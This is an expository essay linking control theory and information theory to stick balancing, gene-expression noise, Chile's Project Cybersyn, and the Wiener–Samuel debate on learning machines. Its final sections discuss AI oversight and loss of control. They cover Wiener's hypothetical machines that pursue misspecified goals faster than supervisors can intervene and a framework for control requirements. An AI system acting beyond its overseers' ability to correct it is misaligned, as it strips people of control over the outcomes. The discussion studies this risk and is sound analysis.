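Balancing the one-metre stick takes at least 4.5 bits a second. A 25-centimetre stick falls twice as fast and needs 9 bits a second, which fits the common experience that short sticks are harder to balance.

### Disturbances that keep coming

The two-bit link in the table can make the range as narrow as the computer likes, because nothing disturbs the stick after the start. Now suppose gusts can tilt the stick by up to half a degree either way during each step. Each step then adds one degree to the range, which settles at

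w = 1/(1 − 3/2ᴿ)

| Bits per step | Final range |
|---|---|
| 1 | Grows without limit |
| 2 | 4° |
| 3 | 1.6° |
| 4 | 1.23° |
| 8 | 1.01° |

The second bit keeps the stick from falling. Each further bit narrows the range by less, and no number of bits can narrow it below one degree, because the computer cannot correct a gust before the sensor detects it.

Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give a similar example with a growth factor of 1.5 and a link of one bit per step. The sensor reports only whether the state is positive or negative, and the controller always pushes by 1.5 units in the opposite direction. If disturbances are no larger than half a unit and the state starts at zero, the state stays between −2 and 2 forever.

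The theorem assumes that disturbances can take any value within a range, so there is an exception when they can't. If the growth factor is 4, the usual minimum is 2 bits per step. But if the starting state is known and every disturbance is exactly +1 or −1, one bit per step is enough, because the only unknown is the sign of each disturbance.

### Systems with several unstable motions

In the 1990s, Wong and Brockett studied control over links of limited capacity. According to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014), the pioneering work in this field showed that a critical data rate exists and depends only on the product of the system's unstable growth factors. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with a more general version of this result, and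 credits Nair and Evans, and Sahai and Mitter, with versions for noisy systems.

For a linear system with several independent motions, or modes, the condition is

R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|

Each λᵢ is the growth factor of one mode, and the sum includes only those greater than 1 in magnitude. A machine whose modes have growth factors of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 per step needs log₂ 3 + log₂ 1.5 = 2.17 bits per step. The third mode decays on its own and needs no bits, but its decay does not reduce the number of bits needed for the other two.

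Real machines may not have fixed growth factors. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a link with a finite number of bits per step can stabilise a system whose growth factor varies randomly with no upper limit, if the controller's strategy changes over time. For nonlinear systems, *Invariance Properties* points out that holding a system at one point, keeping it within a set and stabilising it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems. In linear systems, similar methods solve all three and give the same formula.

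Practical schemes often use more than the minimum data rate. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) gives a method for stabilizing a system despite unknown disturbances. Its data rate is generally higher than necessary, but a designer can make the excess as small as desired by choosing how the sensor divides up the range to suit the system's structure.

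### When a late bit is worthless

Codes that approach Shannon's capacity generally make the receiver wait, and during a ten-step wait the stick's lean grows 59,049-fold. A link can therefore have far more capacity than the theorem requires and still be useless for control.

Suppose each radio packet holds 1,000 bits, and the link loses one packet in five at random. The link's capacity is then 800 bits per step, about 500 times the minimum. A run of k lost packets has a probability of 0.2ᵏ, and by the time it ends, the effect of an uncorrected gust has grown by a factor of 3ᵏ. Each extra lost packet therefore multiplies a run's contribution to the average size of the error by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and its contribution to the mean square error by 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so longer runs add less to the average size but more to the mean square.

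| Packets lost | Average error | Mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stays bounded | Stays bounded |
| 20% | Stays bounded | Grows without limit |
| 40% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Larger packets would not change these results. To keep the mean square error bounded, the link must lose fewer than one packet in nine.

Sahai and Mitter conclude that Shannon's capacity is too optimistic a measure for control. Zero-error capacity, the rate at which a link can carry information with no chance of error, is too pessimistic. A link that may lose any number of packets in a row has a zero-error capacity of zero, but a controller can still use it to keep the stick up if it loses only one packet in ten.

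Their alternative is anytime capacity, which requires the chance that the receiver still has a given bit wrong to fall exponentially over time. The growth factor determines the necessary rate, and the kind of stability the engineer wants determines how fast the chance of error must fall. For the stick, a bounded mean square error requires the chance of error to fall by more than a factor of nine at each step. However, if the noise is Gaussian and the transmitter's power is limited, ordinary capacity gives the right answer and a simple linear controller is enough.

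When a system has several unstable modes, even anytime capacity cannot be a single number. The second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that each mode needs its own reliable stream of messages. Under the mean square test, a mode that grows by a factor of 3 can be stabilized with up to 11% of its messages lost, and one that grows by a factor of 1.5 with up to 44% lost. Giving both streams the same protection may waste capacity on the slower mode.

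Sahai and Mitter also describe a seeming paradox. Once a controller works, the system is no longer unstable, so an outsider who only wants a record of its movements can use ordinary codes and wait for the data. The sensor inside the loop observes the same movements but still needs a link good enough for the unstable system, because the stick would fall if the sensor's messages arrived as late as the outsider's data.

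### When the sensor is the bottleneck

The classical theorem assumes that the sensor measures the state perfectly and that only the link limits the flow of information. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, move the limit to the sensor. They count only the information in each reading that the controller could not have worked out from earlier readings. They prove that this must average at least Σ log₂ |λᵢ| bits per step, however the controller uses the readings.

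For example, suppose a sensor measures the stick's lean with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and no gusts disturb the stick. The uncertainty before each reading settles at a standard deviation of 0.28 degrees, and the reading reduces it to 0.094 degrees. This threefold reduction, or 1.58 bits, offsets the tripling during the next step. A sensor with errors ten times as large would supply the same number of bits, but the uncertainty before and after each reading would be ten times as large. A gauge that goes off its scale, as several did at Three Mile Island, may supply too few bits.

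A controller can receive enough information and still make a large error. Suppose a reading narrows the stick's angle to within 0.01 degrees of either upright or a 10-degree lean. The possible angles cover only 0.04 degrees in total, so the entropy is low, but the controller's best estimate may be off by 5 degrees. Li and colleagues therefore add a term for how far the uncertainty departs from a normal distribution, and prove that a rate above the total is enough under some further conditions. The extra term is zero for linear sensors with Gaussian noise.

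### Counting molecules in a cell

A living cell also controls quantities through narrow channels. The number of copies of a protein or a messenger RNA (the molecule that carries a gene's instructions) varies because the cell makes and destroys the molecules one at a time, at random moments. If the cell makes them at a constant average rate and each has the same chance of breaking down at any moment, the variance of the number equals its mean. For an average of 100 copies, the standard deviation is 10.

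Negative feedback can reduce this variation by slowing production when there are too many copies. Unlike the stick's tilt, the number of copies does not grow without limit when uncontrolled, so keeping it bounded requires no minimum data rate. But the feedback depends on signal molecules, which also appear at random. Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson (2010), in *Fundamental limits on the suppression of molecular fluctuations*, proved that the smallest possible standard deviation falls only with the fourth root of the number of signalling events. Halving it takes 16 times as many events, and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many.

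The fourth root comes from having to balance two errors:

1. To estimate the number of target molecules, the feedback has to count signals over some period τ. If signals appear at a rate N, the variance of the counting error is proportional to 1/(Nτ).
2. While the count continues, random births and deaths change the number of target molecules. The variance from these changes is proportional to τ.
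3. In suitable units, the total variance is τ + 1/(Nτ), which is smallest when τ = 1/√N.
4. The smallest variance is then 2/√N. The standard deviation is its square root, so it falls with the fourth root of N.

With 10,000 times as many signals, for example, the best counting period is a hundredth as long. The variance falls by a factor of only 100, and the standard deviation by a factor of 10.

Hinczewski and Thirumalai (2016), in *Noise control in gene regulatory networks with negative feedback*, quote the exact limit. Let B be the average number of signal molecules that each target molecule produces in its lifetime, and F the variance of the target number divided by its mean. Then

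F ≥ 2/(1 + √(1 + 4B))

They also calculated the best result for linear feedback, using the filter theory Wiener developed for anti-aircraft guns. The next table gives both as percentages of the standard deviation without feedback.

| Signals per target molecule, B | Theoretical limit | Best linear feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 79% | 91% |
| 10 | 52% | 68% |
| 100 | 31% | 43% |
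| 10,000 | 10% | 14% |

The limit is also a case of Ashby's paradox about error control. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in continuous-time control with a biomolecular application* (Nakahira, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives it as F ≥ 1/(1 + C) when feedback acts on production, where C is the capacity of the signalling channel in nats per target lifetime. If the target molecules produce signals in proportion to their number, the signalling rate varies only as much as that number does, and C is at most BF. Substituting BF for C gives the formula above. Feedback that makes the target number steadier therefore reduces the information the signals carry. With 100 target molecules and B = 10,000, about a million signals per lifetime carry no more than about 144 bits.

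### What cells do, and what the limit assumes

Lestas and colleagues noted that cells use brute force where accuracy is essential, transcribing some regulatory genes tens of thousands of times per cell cycle. *Origin and Consequences of the Relationship between Protein Mean and Variance* reports measurements in which no gene had a protein variance significantly below the general trend. This is consistent with the limit but is weak evidence for it, because cells may have no need to suppress the noise further.

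Hinczewski and Thirumalai asked whether a real circuit could come close to the limit. They modelled an engineered yeast gene whose protein represses its own production, using values fitted to earlier experiments. At one concentration of a drug that weakens the repression, the model behaved almost like the best linear filter, whose variance is always within a factor of two of the limit. They also searched a family of nonlinear responses common in cells and found none that did better. Whether any circuit can reach the limit remained open.

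The proof lets the cell use past signals in any way, but it makes assumptions about how the molecules appear. Parag and Vinnicombe describe the fourth-root limit as tight when the signalling rate is proportional to the number of target molecules, and as loose for other encodings. The original result also covered only feedback on production. Nakahira and colleagues extended it to feedback that changes how fast molecules break down. They found that this brings no advantage when the channel has Gaussian noise, and left the question open for other channels.

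Weidemann, Holehouse and colleagues (2023), in *The minimal intrinsic stochasticity of constitutively expressed eukaryotic genes is sub-Poissonian*, found several cell division genes in fission yeast whose messenger RNA varied significantly less than the usual baseline, in which variance equals the mean. They explain this by production and breakdown that each take several steps. The duration of a process with many random steps varies less, relative to its average, than that of a single random step, so variation in messenger RNA can fall without any feedback. The finding shows that the theorem's assumptions do not hold for every gene, though it doesn't refute the theorem itself.

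Suppressing noise can have other drawbacks. Yan, Hilfinger and colleagues, in *Hard Bounds on Molecular Fluctuations in Stochastic Reaction Systems*, report that reducing the fluctuations of one component inevitably increases those of others. Kong and Liu (2026), in *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed*, studied feedback that adds no noise of its own, in networks close to a steady state. They found that it can at most halve the variance without making the network slower or less sensitive to outside signals. To cut the variance to a tenth at the same sensitivity, the network must respond at least five times more slowly.

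### Ashby's law with a clock

Ashby's law and the data-rate theorem both set a minimum capacity for the channel between a system and its regulator. The data-rate theorem also accounts for time and instability, so under it a regulator can need information even when nothing new disturbs the system.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applies cybernetics to software agents built on large language models, states that the entropy of an output is at least the entropy of the disturbances minus the channel's capacity. This formula leaves out the growth of uncertainty in an unstable system, so it can miss the bits that control needs. For a stick with no gusts, it gives a minimum output entropy of zero, although the controller needs 4.5 bits a second as long as any uncertainty about the lean remains.

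The data-rate theorem is also easier to apply to a physical system. Ashby could only assume a figure for the enemy army, but an engineer can film a falling stick and measure its growth factor. She can then slow the radio link until the stick falls and compare that rate with the theoretical minimum. If the stick stayed up at two bits a second, which is below the minimum, then she had measured the growth wrongly, the linear model did not fit, or information was reaching the computer by another route.

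She would also have to check the angle at which the computer was holding the stick. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) warns that a machine can remain predictable while following the wrong path after a fault. If the stick's sensor developed a constant error, the link could still carry enough bits for the computer to hold the stick at a steady lean, but the cart would have to keep accelerating in one direction until it ran out of track.

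## Chile's Project Cybersyn: feedback applied to an economy

Wiener and Ashby both extended their ideas to whole societies, although nobody can calculate how many bits a second it takes to control a country, as an engineer can for a falling stick. Between 1971 and 1973 the British cybernetician Stafford Beer tried to apply these ideas in Chile, with a network that sent daily figures from nationalised factories to a computer in Santiago. The network proved useful during a national strike. There was much less opportunity to test the forecasting software and the control room, which depended more on cybernetic theory.

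### Claims about whole societies

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener claims that we can understand a society only by studying its messages and its means of communication. He gives an example from the American Revolution. By his account, orders for two British armies to meet at Saratoga never left England because of carelessness, and the result was disaster for General Burgoyne's army. Two-way communication would have revealed the mistake.

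The example shows that a missing message can ruin a plan, a much weaker claim than Wiener's thesis. Testing the thesis would require examining many societies or organisations to see whether their patterns of communication explain their successes and failures better than wealth, size or conflicting interests do. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener suggests measuring a group's autonomy by comparing the number of decisions made inside it with the number that enter from outside.

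His objection to organisations in which orders only travel down is easier to test. He complains of businessmen who use yes-men to shield themselves from their employees, and warns that top officials may base policy on a complete misconception of facts their subordinates know. A yes-man can send only one message, so he conveys no information. A researcher could ask managers and workers the same questions about their firm, and see whether managers know more in firms where reports also travel up.

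Ashby wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "1 man-power". However much authority a dictator has, the law of requisite variety limits him, like Ashby's general, to what one person can take in and act on. Observation could show only how much that is. The limit also doesn't measure the harm he can do, since his decision whether to invade a neighbour carries just one bit of information if both choices are equally likely.

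### Five figures a day

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in November 1970 and set out to create a socialist economy by democratic means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies, according to *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006). The state development agency, CORFO, had to oversee them. The government divided the new management posts equally among its political parties, and some of the managers it appointed were unqualified or corrupt.

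Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer and senior CORFO official, had read Beer's books and wrote to him in July 1971. Beer had worked in the steel industry, where he began to apply cybernetics to management after reading Wiener in 1950. He arrived in Chile that November and won Allende's support. The project became known as Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". Medina describes how its feedback was supposed to work:

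1. Engineers visited a plant, drew a flow chart of its operations and chose about five important quantities to report. These might include raw materials used or energy needed. One measure, "social unease", was the proportion of the workforce absent that day.
2. The firm sent its figures to Santiago once a day by telex, a network of machines that type messages to one another over a wire.
3. A suite of programs called Cyberstride checked each figure against an acceptable range and used past figures to detect trends. It discarded ordinary results.
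4. An unusual result produced an alert, which went first to the firm's manager.
5. If he did not correct the problem within a set time, the alert went to the committee for his sector of industry, and then to CORFO's general management.
6. In the most difficult cases, senior officials would meet in an operations room with seven chairs and a set of screens. There they could also use a simulator of the Chilean economy to try out their plans.

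The team worked with modest equipment. It used a telex network that had been used to track satellites, and Rhizome's *Project Cybersyn* says that Beer also found about 500 abandoned telex machines in a factory. The team had only one computer available. It began with an IBM machine, but had to wait more than 48 hours for results and moved to a less busy one made by Burroughs.

### Two ways to reduce variety

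No small group of officials could respond to every event in more than a hundred firms. Beer's first answer to Ashby's law was to filter what reached them. Suppose that 100 firms each report five figures a day, and that each figure can take any of 100 values. The reports can then carry up to

500 × log₂ 100 = 3,300 bits a day

If the program flags 1% of the figures at random, the officials receive five alerts on an average day. The flags carry 0.081 bits of information per figure, as with the elevator that is late on 1% of calls, or about 40 bits a day. The filter cuts the flow of information by almost 99%.

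This does no harm if the discarded differences would not have changed what the officials did, as with the differences Ashby's photographer could ignore. But a figure within the normal range may be an early sign of trouble, and a figure outside it may be a chance variation. The next table shows the trade-off between missing the first and reporting the second, for 500 figures that vary independently from day to day and follow the normal distribution.

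| Limit for an alert | False alerts a day | Average time to detect a lasting fall of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations from the average | 23 | 2 days |
| Three standard deviations from the average | 1.3 | 6 days |

Looking for trends improves the compromise. The average of four days' figures has half the standard deviation of a single day's figure, so the same fall is four standard deviations instead of two. A program with a limit of three standard deviations would detect the fall 84% of the time from the first four days' figures after it.

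Beer's second answer was to leave most of the regulation to the factories. His "viable system model", based loosely on the human nervous system, has five levels. The lower three deal with daily operations, and the upper two with planning and overall direction. He believed that the worker, the firm and the state all shared this structure, so each could handle most of its own problems.

Suppose that the managers solve nine-tenths of the five daily alerts in time, and the sector committees solve nine-tenths of the rest. CORFO's general management would then receive one alert every 20 days. As with Ashby's two thousand air-conditioners, most of the responses no longer have to come from the top. However, a manager's freedom to act is of little use if he needs a spare part that only the government can import.

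Such a problem also takes time to reach someone who can solve it. *Beer's ideas*, a summary of his work, lists four levels of control: firm, branch, sector and total. An alert therefore reaches the top only if the problem remains unsolved through three waiting periods, which would take 15 days if each lasted five. Shorter periods would bring help sooner, but would interrupt managers who were about to solve the problem themselves. Beer called the choice of these periods "designing freedom".

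### The October strike

The team hoped to finish the whole system by October 1972. Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972, but the prototype operations room was not ready until late December and could do very little even then. The economic simulator never got beyond the experimental stage. By May 1973 the system at least partly included 26.7% of the nationalised industries, which accounted for half of the sector's revenue.

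In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truck drivers went on strike to stop the government from creating a state-owned competitor. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them to try to shut down the economy. Flores set up an emergency centre, where officials and members of the Cybersyn team monitored some 2,000 telexes a day from all over the country. That averages one every 43 seconds, far more than one person could read and act on.

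Medina concludes that the network helped the government react quickly and use its limited resources better. Gustavo Silva, then in charge of energy at CORFO, told her that the network had coordinated the 200 trucks still loyal to the government. Herman Schwember, a member of the team, wrote to Beer a few weeks after the strike that their influence had grown beyond anything they had imagined. Allende soon made Flores minister of the economy.

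This evidence supports the usefulness of the telex network, the only part of Cybersyn the government used regularly, but not that of the forecasting software, Cyberstride. Cyberstride was designed to find the few unusual figures among many ordinary ones, and a national strike makes most figures unusual. If it flagged every firm, the flags would no longer help officials decide where to send a truck. Officials could learn from a telex message which factory was short of flour and which road was open.

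The evidence that the network helped is incomplete. Flores and Silva gave their interviews about 30 years later, and both had worked for the government that the network was said to have saved. Measuring its contribution would require knowing how many more loads the 200 trucks delivered than they would have with orders given by telephone. Better communication also could not increase the number of trucks. The strike ended with three senior officers in Allende's cabinet, so political concessions also seem to have played a part.

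### Late reports and false ones

After the strike, CORFO combined the incoming data into a daily report, which a messenger took to the presidential palace. The figures were several days old, but the government had previously waited six months for economic statistics. The value of this improvement depends on how fast the economy changes. The formula for aircraft tracks gives a rough estimate of how much information an old figure carries about the current one.

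| Age of the figure | If the correlation is 0.9 from one week to the next | If it is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.8 bits | 3.4 bits |
| 6 months | 0.003 bits | 0.65 bits |

Six-month-old data is almost useless for a factory whose output changes quickly, but still somewhat useful to a minister tracking a national total that changes slowly. In his early reports, Beer promised control in "real time", but the daily reports took several days to compile, and the team was frustrated at having to keep reminding factory managers to send their data.

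A report that arrives on time may still be false. A manager who wants to avoid attention can report ordinary figures, and a program that flags only unusual figures will not catch him. The best remedy is an independent source. For example, if the manager of a textile mill reports normal production, the clothing factories it supplies can report whether the cloth has arrived.

Beer's design also gave managers less reason to lie, since they would hear of a problem first and have time to fix it. *Project Cybersyn*, a set of notes on the project's history, likewise describes a plan to send each factory the computer's analysis of its figures.

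But Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that in practice his office received the data every afternoon, processed them and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the managers. The system therefore had the opposite fault to the organisations Wiener criticised, because reports went up but did not come back down. A manager who is not alerted cannot correct a problem before his superiors learn of it, and has good reason to disguise the next one.

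### People who know that they are measured

Workers, unlike a bath with a thermometer in it, may behave differently because they are being measured. If the government judges unrest by absenteeism, workers can turn up and do very little, and the index will show no problem. Absenteeism then carries less information about unrest than it did before the government started using it.

Sometimes a change in behaviour is the purpose of the measurement. Raimundo Beca, who managed the appliance maker MADEMSA, told Medina that his employees based bonuses on the production figures and that this encouraged them to work for collective output. The figures were feedback for the workers as well as for the government in Santiago. The benefit depends on whether the figure measures what the factory needs. If the bonus depended only on the number of refrigerators, the workers could earn it by making small ones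 or skipping inspections.

MADEMSA stopped work on Cybersyn when Beca left, since the channel depended on someone there wanting it. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories for the project, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not seen a single manager really motivated by Cybersyn's central idea. Managers accepted the new tools only as a more effective way to manage as they always had.

### Who the system would serve

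Critics thought Cybersyn gave the government too much power. The Chilean news magazine *Ercilla* compared it to Orwell's Big Brother, and *New Scientist* and *Science for People* in Britain accused it of being too centralised. Herb Grosch, an American computer expert, called the idea beastly and did not believe that Beer's team could build such a model in a few months with primitive equipment. He was right about the simulator, but the telex network, a simpler part of the system, did work.

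Allende had asked Beer for a decentralising, anti-bureaucratic system that was open to workers. Raúl Espejo, the project's technical director, recalls in Jungle World, a German weekly, that Allende strongly opposed the Soviet model of centralisation. But Allende also said that his government favoured a centralised economy in which companies would have to follow its plans. Beer's waiting periods were meant to protect the factories from interference, but whoever set them could shorten them.

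The criticism applies more to how Cybersyn was carried out than to how it was designed. Engineers had instructions to build the factory models with workers' committees, but Medina found that they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with management. Most workers never heard of the system. The operations room had large buttons instead of keyboards because Beer expected its users to be men who could not type, and he wanted them to use the machine without a female typist. Medina takes this choice as a sign that the distribution of power would not change.

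Beer warned that his tools "could become instruments of oppression" if people adopted them without the new form of management. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

Ashby's limit is little protection against abuse, because a few officials who cannot run every factory in a country can still single out a manager to dismiss or a town to deprive of supplies. Wiener thought that control of the means of communication was the main thing preventing large societies from regulating themselves. He thought small communities, where people cannot hide from their neighbours' opinion, regulated themselves better. He did not expect the free market to regulate a large society, because buyers and sellers form coalitions and then betray one another.

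Beer also proposed a channel from citizens to the government. In March 1972 he suggested putting meters in a representative sample of homes, so that people could show their pleasure or displeasure while watching a political speech on television. Wiener had said that applause gives an actor some two-way communication with his audience, and the meters would have done the same for a president. He could have learned from them that a speech about food shortages had gone badly, but not whether viewers disliked his policy or his explanation of it, or what they wanted instead.

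### Too little history to learn from

Wiener had doubted from the start that his methods could do much for society. When the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to apply them to social and economic problems, he replied that a statistician needs a long series collected under nearly constant conditions, but social statistics come in very short runs. He saw little use, for example, in combining figures on the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process, which changed how manufacturers made steel.

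More frequent reports only partly solve this problem. A factory that reports every working day supplies about 250 figures a year, compared with two if it reports every six months. But if each day's figure has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous day's, the 250 figures estimate the average only as precisely as about 13 independent ones would. And if the factory changes its product in July, figures from the spring may be a poor guide to the autumn.

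This also affects the alerts. A standard deviation estimated from ten independent figures is typically about 24% too high or too low, so a limit intended to lie three standard deviations from the average may actually lie at 2.3 or 3.7. The programmer intended one false alert every 370 days, but a limit at 2.3 would produce one about every 47 days, and a limit at 3.7 only one every 4,600 days.

Wiener's objection applied more strongly to the economic simulator. When it failed a test on national statistics, the team blamed the delay in collecting the data. Faster data might have helped, but the economy was also changing in ways the model did not cover. Prices were rising rapidly, goods were scarce, and traders were hoarding them for the black market. Medina argues that the engineers had only some of the variables they needed to model a system that kept changing. Beer later admitted that the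 model could not adequately represent the changes during Allende's term.

The telex network needed much less historical data than the simulator. An official who learns that a factory has run out of fuel can send some without records of many earlier shortages, just as a driver corrects a swerve when it happens. The simulator's designer faced the same difficulty as Wiener did with flights 303 and 304. Feedback can replace some prediction if the response arrives before the damage is done, but a government that must decide today whether to build a power station cannot wait to see the result.

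Three days before the military coup of 11 September 1973, Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. The coup ended the experiment. Military officers tried to understand the room, failed, and dismantled it. Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) confirms that Cybersyn was never complete.

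## Machines that learn: Wiener's warning, Samuel's reply and tests on language models

Officials in Santiago could act on figures several days old because most factories change slowly. A decade earlier, Wiener (1960) had warned in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may be unable to correct a machine in time if it finishes acting before anyone understands what it is doing. One of his main examples was a program that learned to play checkers. Arthur Samuel (1901–1990), the IBM computer scientist who had written a well-known program of this kind, published a refutation in *Science* four months later.

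Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether a machine can be original. Wiener's warning about delay does not depend on the answer, and it has become more pressing now that people use language models to check the output of other language models. Such a checker is fast enough, but it can correct errors only if it has the information to recognise them.

### A machine that finishes first

Wiener rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in, and that people can therefore always interrupt it and change its policy. He accepted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but this may happen long after the machine has completed its task. Similarly, a car going too fast for its driver's reactions can hit a wall before he can respond to what he sees.

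The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and makes the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops periodically to work out which weights would have distinguished won games from lost ones, then plays on with them. This is an example of Wiener's policy-feedback.

For example, suppose move A gains one piece, while move B gains two points of mobility but no pieces. If a piece has a weight of 3 and a point of mobility has a weight of 1, A scores 3 and B scores 2, so the machine plays A. If its record of past games leads it to change both weights to 2, A scores 2 and B scores 4, so it plays B. The programmer chose the factors and the method of learning, but not the new weights or the move.

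According to Wiener, checkers machines could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He thought they had therefore escaped their makers' completely effective control. They still played clumsily when only a few pieces were left, because most of them used the same strategy throughout the game.

Wiener regarded human supervision as a feedback loop. The supervisor needs a switch that can stop the machine, and he needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared a supervisor without that knowledge to a patient who has strong muscles but falls because he receives no signals from his joints. In Ashby's terms, such a supervisor has enough responses but too little information to choose among them.

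Wiener's industrial example is a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than he can sell, about 1.8 million will be left over after six months, whereas with a weekly report he could stop at 70,000.

The factory has carried out its instructions perfectly, but those instructions do not express what the owner wants. Wiener's more dangerous example was a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war. Fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene in time, they must be sure that the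 machine's purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

His argument applies to a machine only if four conditions hold:

- People need longer to understand what the machine is doing than the machine needs to do it.
- They cannot undo the harm at an acceptable cost. A factory owner can melt down surplus bottles, but nobody can reverse a nuclear attack.
- The machine's purpose differs from what they want in a way that matters.
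- No automatic safeguard stops the machine in time. An elevator lock, for example, can keep a door shut without waiting for a person to notice that the car is late.

Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible. This part of his argument is weaker, because a slave has wishes of his own before anyone gives him an order. Wiener did not show that a machine must acquire wishes, and the bottle factory causes trouble without having any.

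### Samuel's refutation

The press treated Wiener as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. Samuel objected to any suggestion that a machine has powers of its own. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply:

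1. A machine does nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
2. Its apparent intentions are those that the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary intentions that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer also specified.
3. Apart from an occasional malfunction, therefore, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".
4. Anyone who denies this must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

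Samuel's position fits the checkers example well. The programmer told the machine to win, listed the factors and supplied a rule for changing their weights. The preference for mobility follows from the aim of winning, the rule and the record of games, so it is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, and explaining it doesn't require attributing any other intention to the machine.

The final step is less secure. A person can accept the second alternative, that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's, without believing in magic. A machine also does not need a will to have a purpose in the sense that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used in 1943, which was behaviour that reduces an error.

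Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and wrote that machines ought, in fairness, to take over some of the problems that seemed to require human intelligence. Nearly twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on Wiener's 1952 article about automatic machinery. Samuel (1981) found the article level-headed but thought that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He believed that those fears had proved largely unjustified and that computers had made a very large positive contribution. In a draft, he accused people who shared Wiener's view of blaming the computer for human failings.

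In the 1952 article, Wiener had written that machines were dangerous because they embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had an independent will. Samuel considered this conclusion still valid. But he attributed Wiener's complacency in 1952 to a belief that computers would always be far less complex than brains, and said that this gap had since narrowed greatly. On this account, Wiener's reason for confidence had weakened, so Samuel needed a separate reason for his own, which was that a machine has no will.

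### Where the two men disagree

The disagreement about originality depends partly on what counts as "putting in". As Samuel argues, the program and the record of past games together determine the machine's next move, so someone with both, and enough time, has no uncertainty about it. But Wiener is right that the move can surprise a programmer who knows the program but not the current weights. If he thinks the machine is equally likely to play A or B, he has 1 bit of uncertainty. The two observers have different information about the same behaviour, like the guest and the owner of the cringing dog.

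Samuel's four steps do not settle the question of delay, because none of them concerns how quickly a person can work out what follows from the instructions. Suppose the machine makes one move a minute and the programmer needs eight hours to derive one move by hand. The machine will have made 480 moves by the time he has derived the first.

He could check a random sample instead. If 1% of the moves are bad, he will need 100 checks on average to find the first. By then the machine will have made 48,000 moves, about 480 of them bad. He can estimate from the sample how often the machine errs, but sampling does not prevent most of the errors.

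To reassure the owner of the bottle factory, Samuel would also have to argue that a programmer can foresee the important consequences of his instructions, or at least discover them in time. This is plausible for a simple program that deals with few situations. But it does not follow from the machine's lack of a will, because a machine without a will can still produce unwanted bottles if its instructions imply them.

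Wiener's and Samuel's views also overlapped on human responsibility. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that machines could gain the upper hand if people failed to take a realistic attitude, and he called the danger essentially one of "intellectual laziness". Samuel could have accepted much of this, though he thought the danger was far smaller.

*Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), on AI in education, says that Wiener's caution about purposes has been largely disregarded but that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has returned to it. Russell asks how to make the objectives of very capable machines agree with human values. Ashby's law takes the desired outcome as given, so it helps only with the separate question of whether people have the information and responses to reach it.

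### Ashby's law and the control of AI

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that many writers discuss losing control of AI without saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. A person can therefore have control over his life without controlling everything around him. Controlling some things may also not be enough, as when a farmer has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook.

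They propose four requirements for control, and the bottle factory can fail to meet any of them.

| Requirement | How the bottle factory could fail |
|---|---|
| The owner can set goals and change them | A contract prevents him from lowering the production target |
| A loop of sensing, deciding and acting works | The sales figures arrive six months late |
| The responses have requisite variety | The machines have no setting between full production and a complete stop |
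| The goals of the parts agree with the goals of the whole | The production department aims for volume while the owner needs profit |

Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, even if no AI gains it. For example, if a faulty program disrupts the food supply, people may no longer be able to feed themselves reliably, though the program has no power over them. The conclusion follows if we accept the definition, but the definition also covers many failures that have nothing to do with AI. They themselves say that the potential for such loss of control has long existed.

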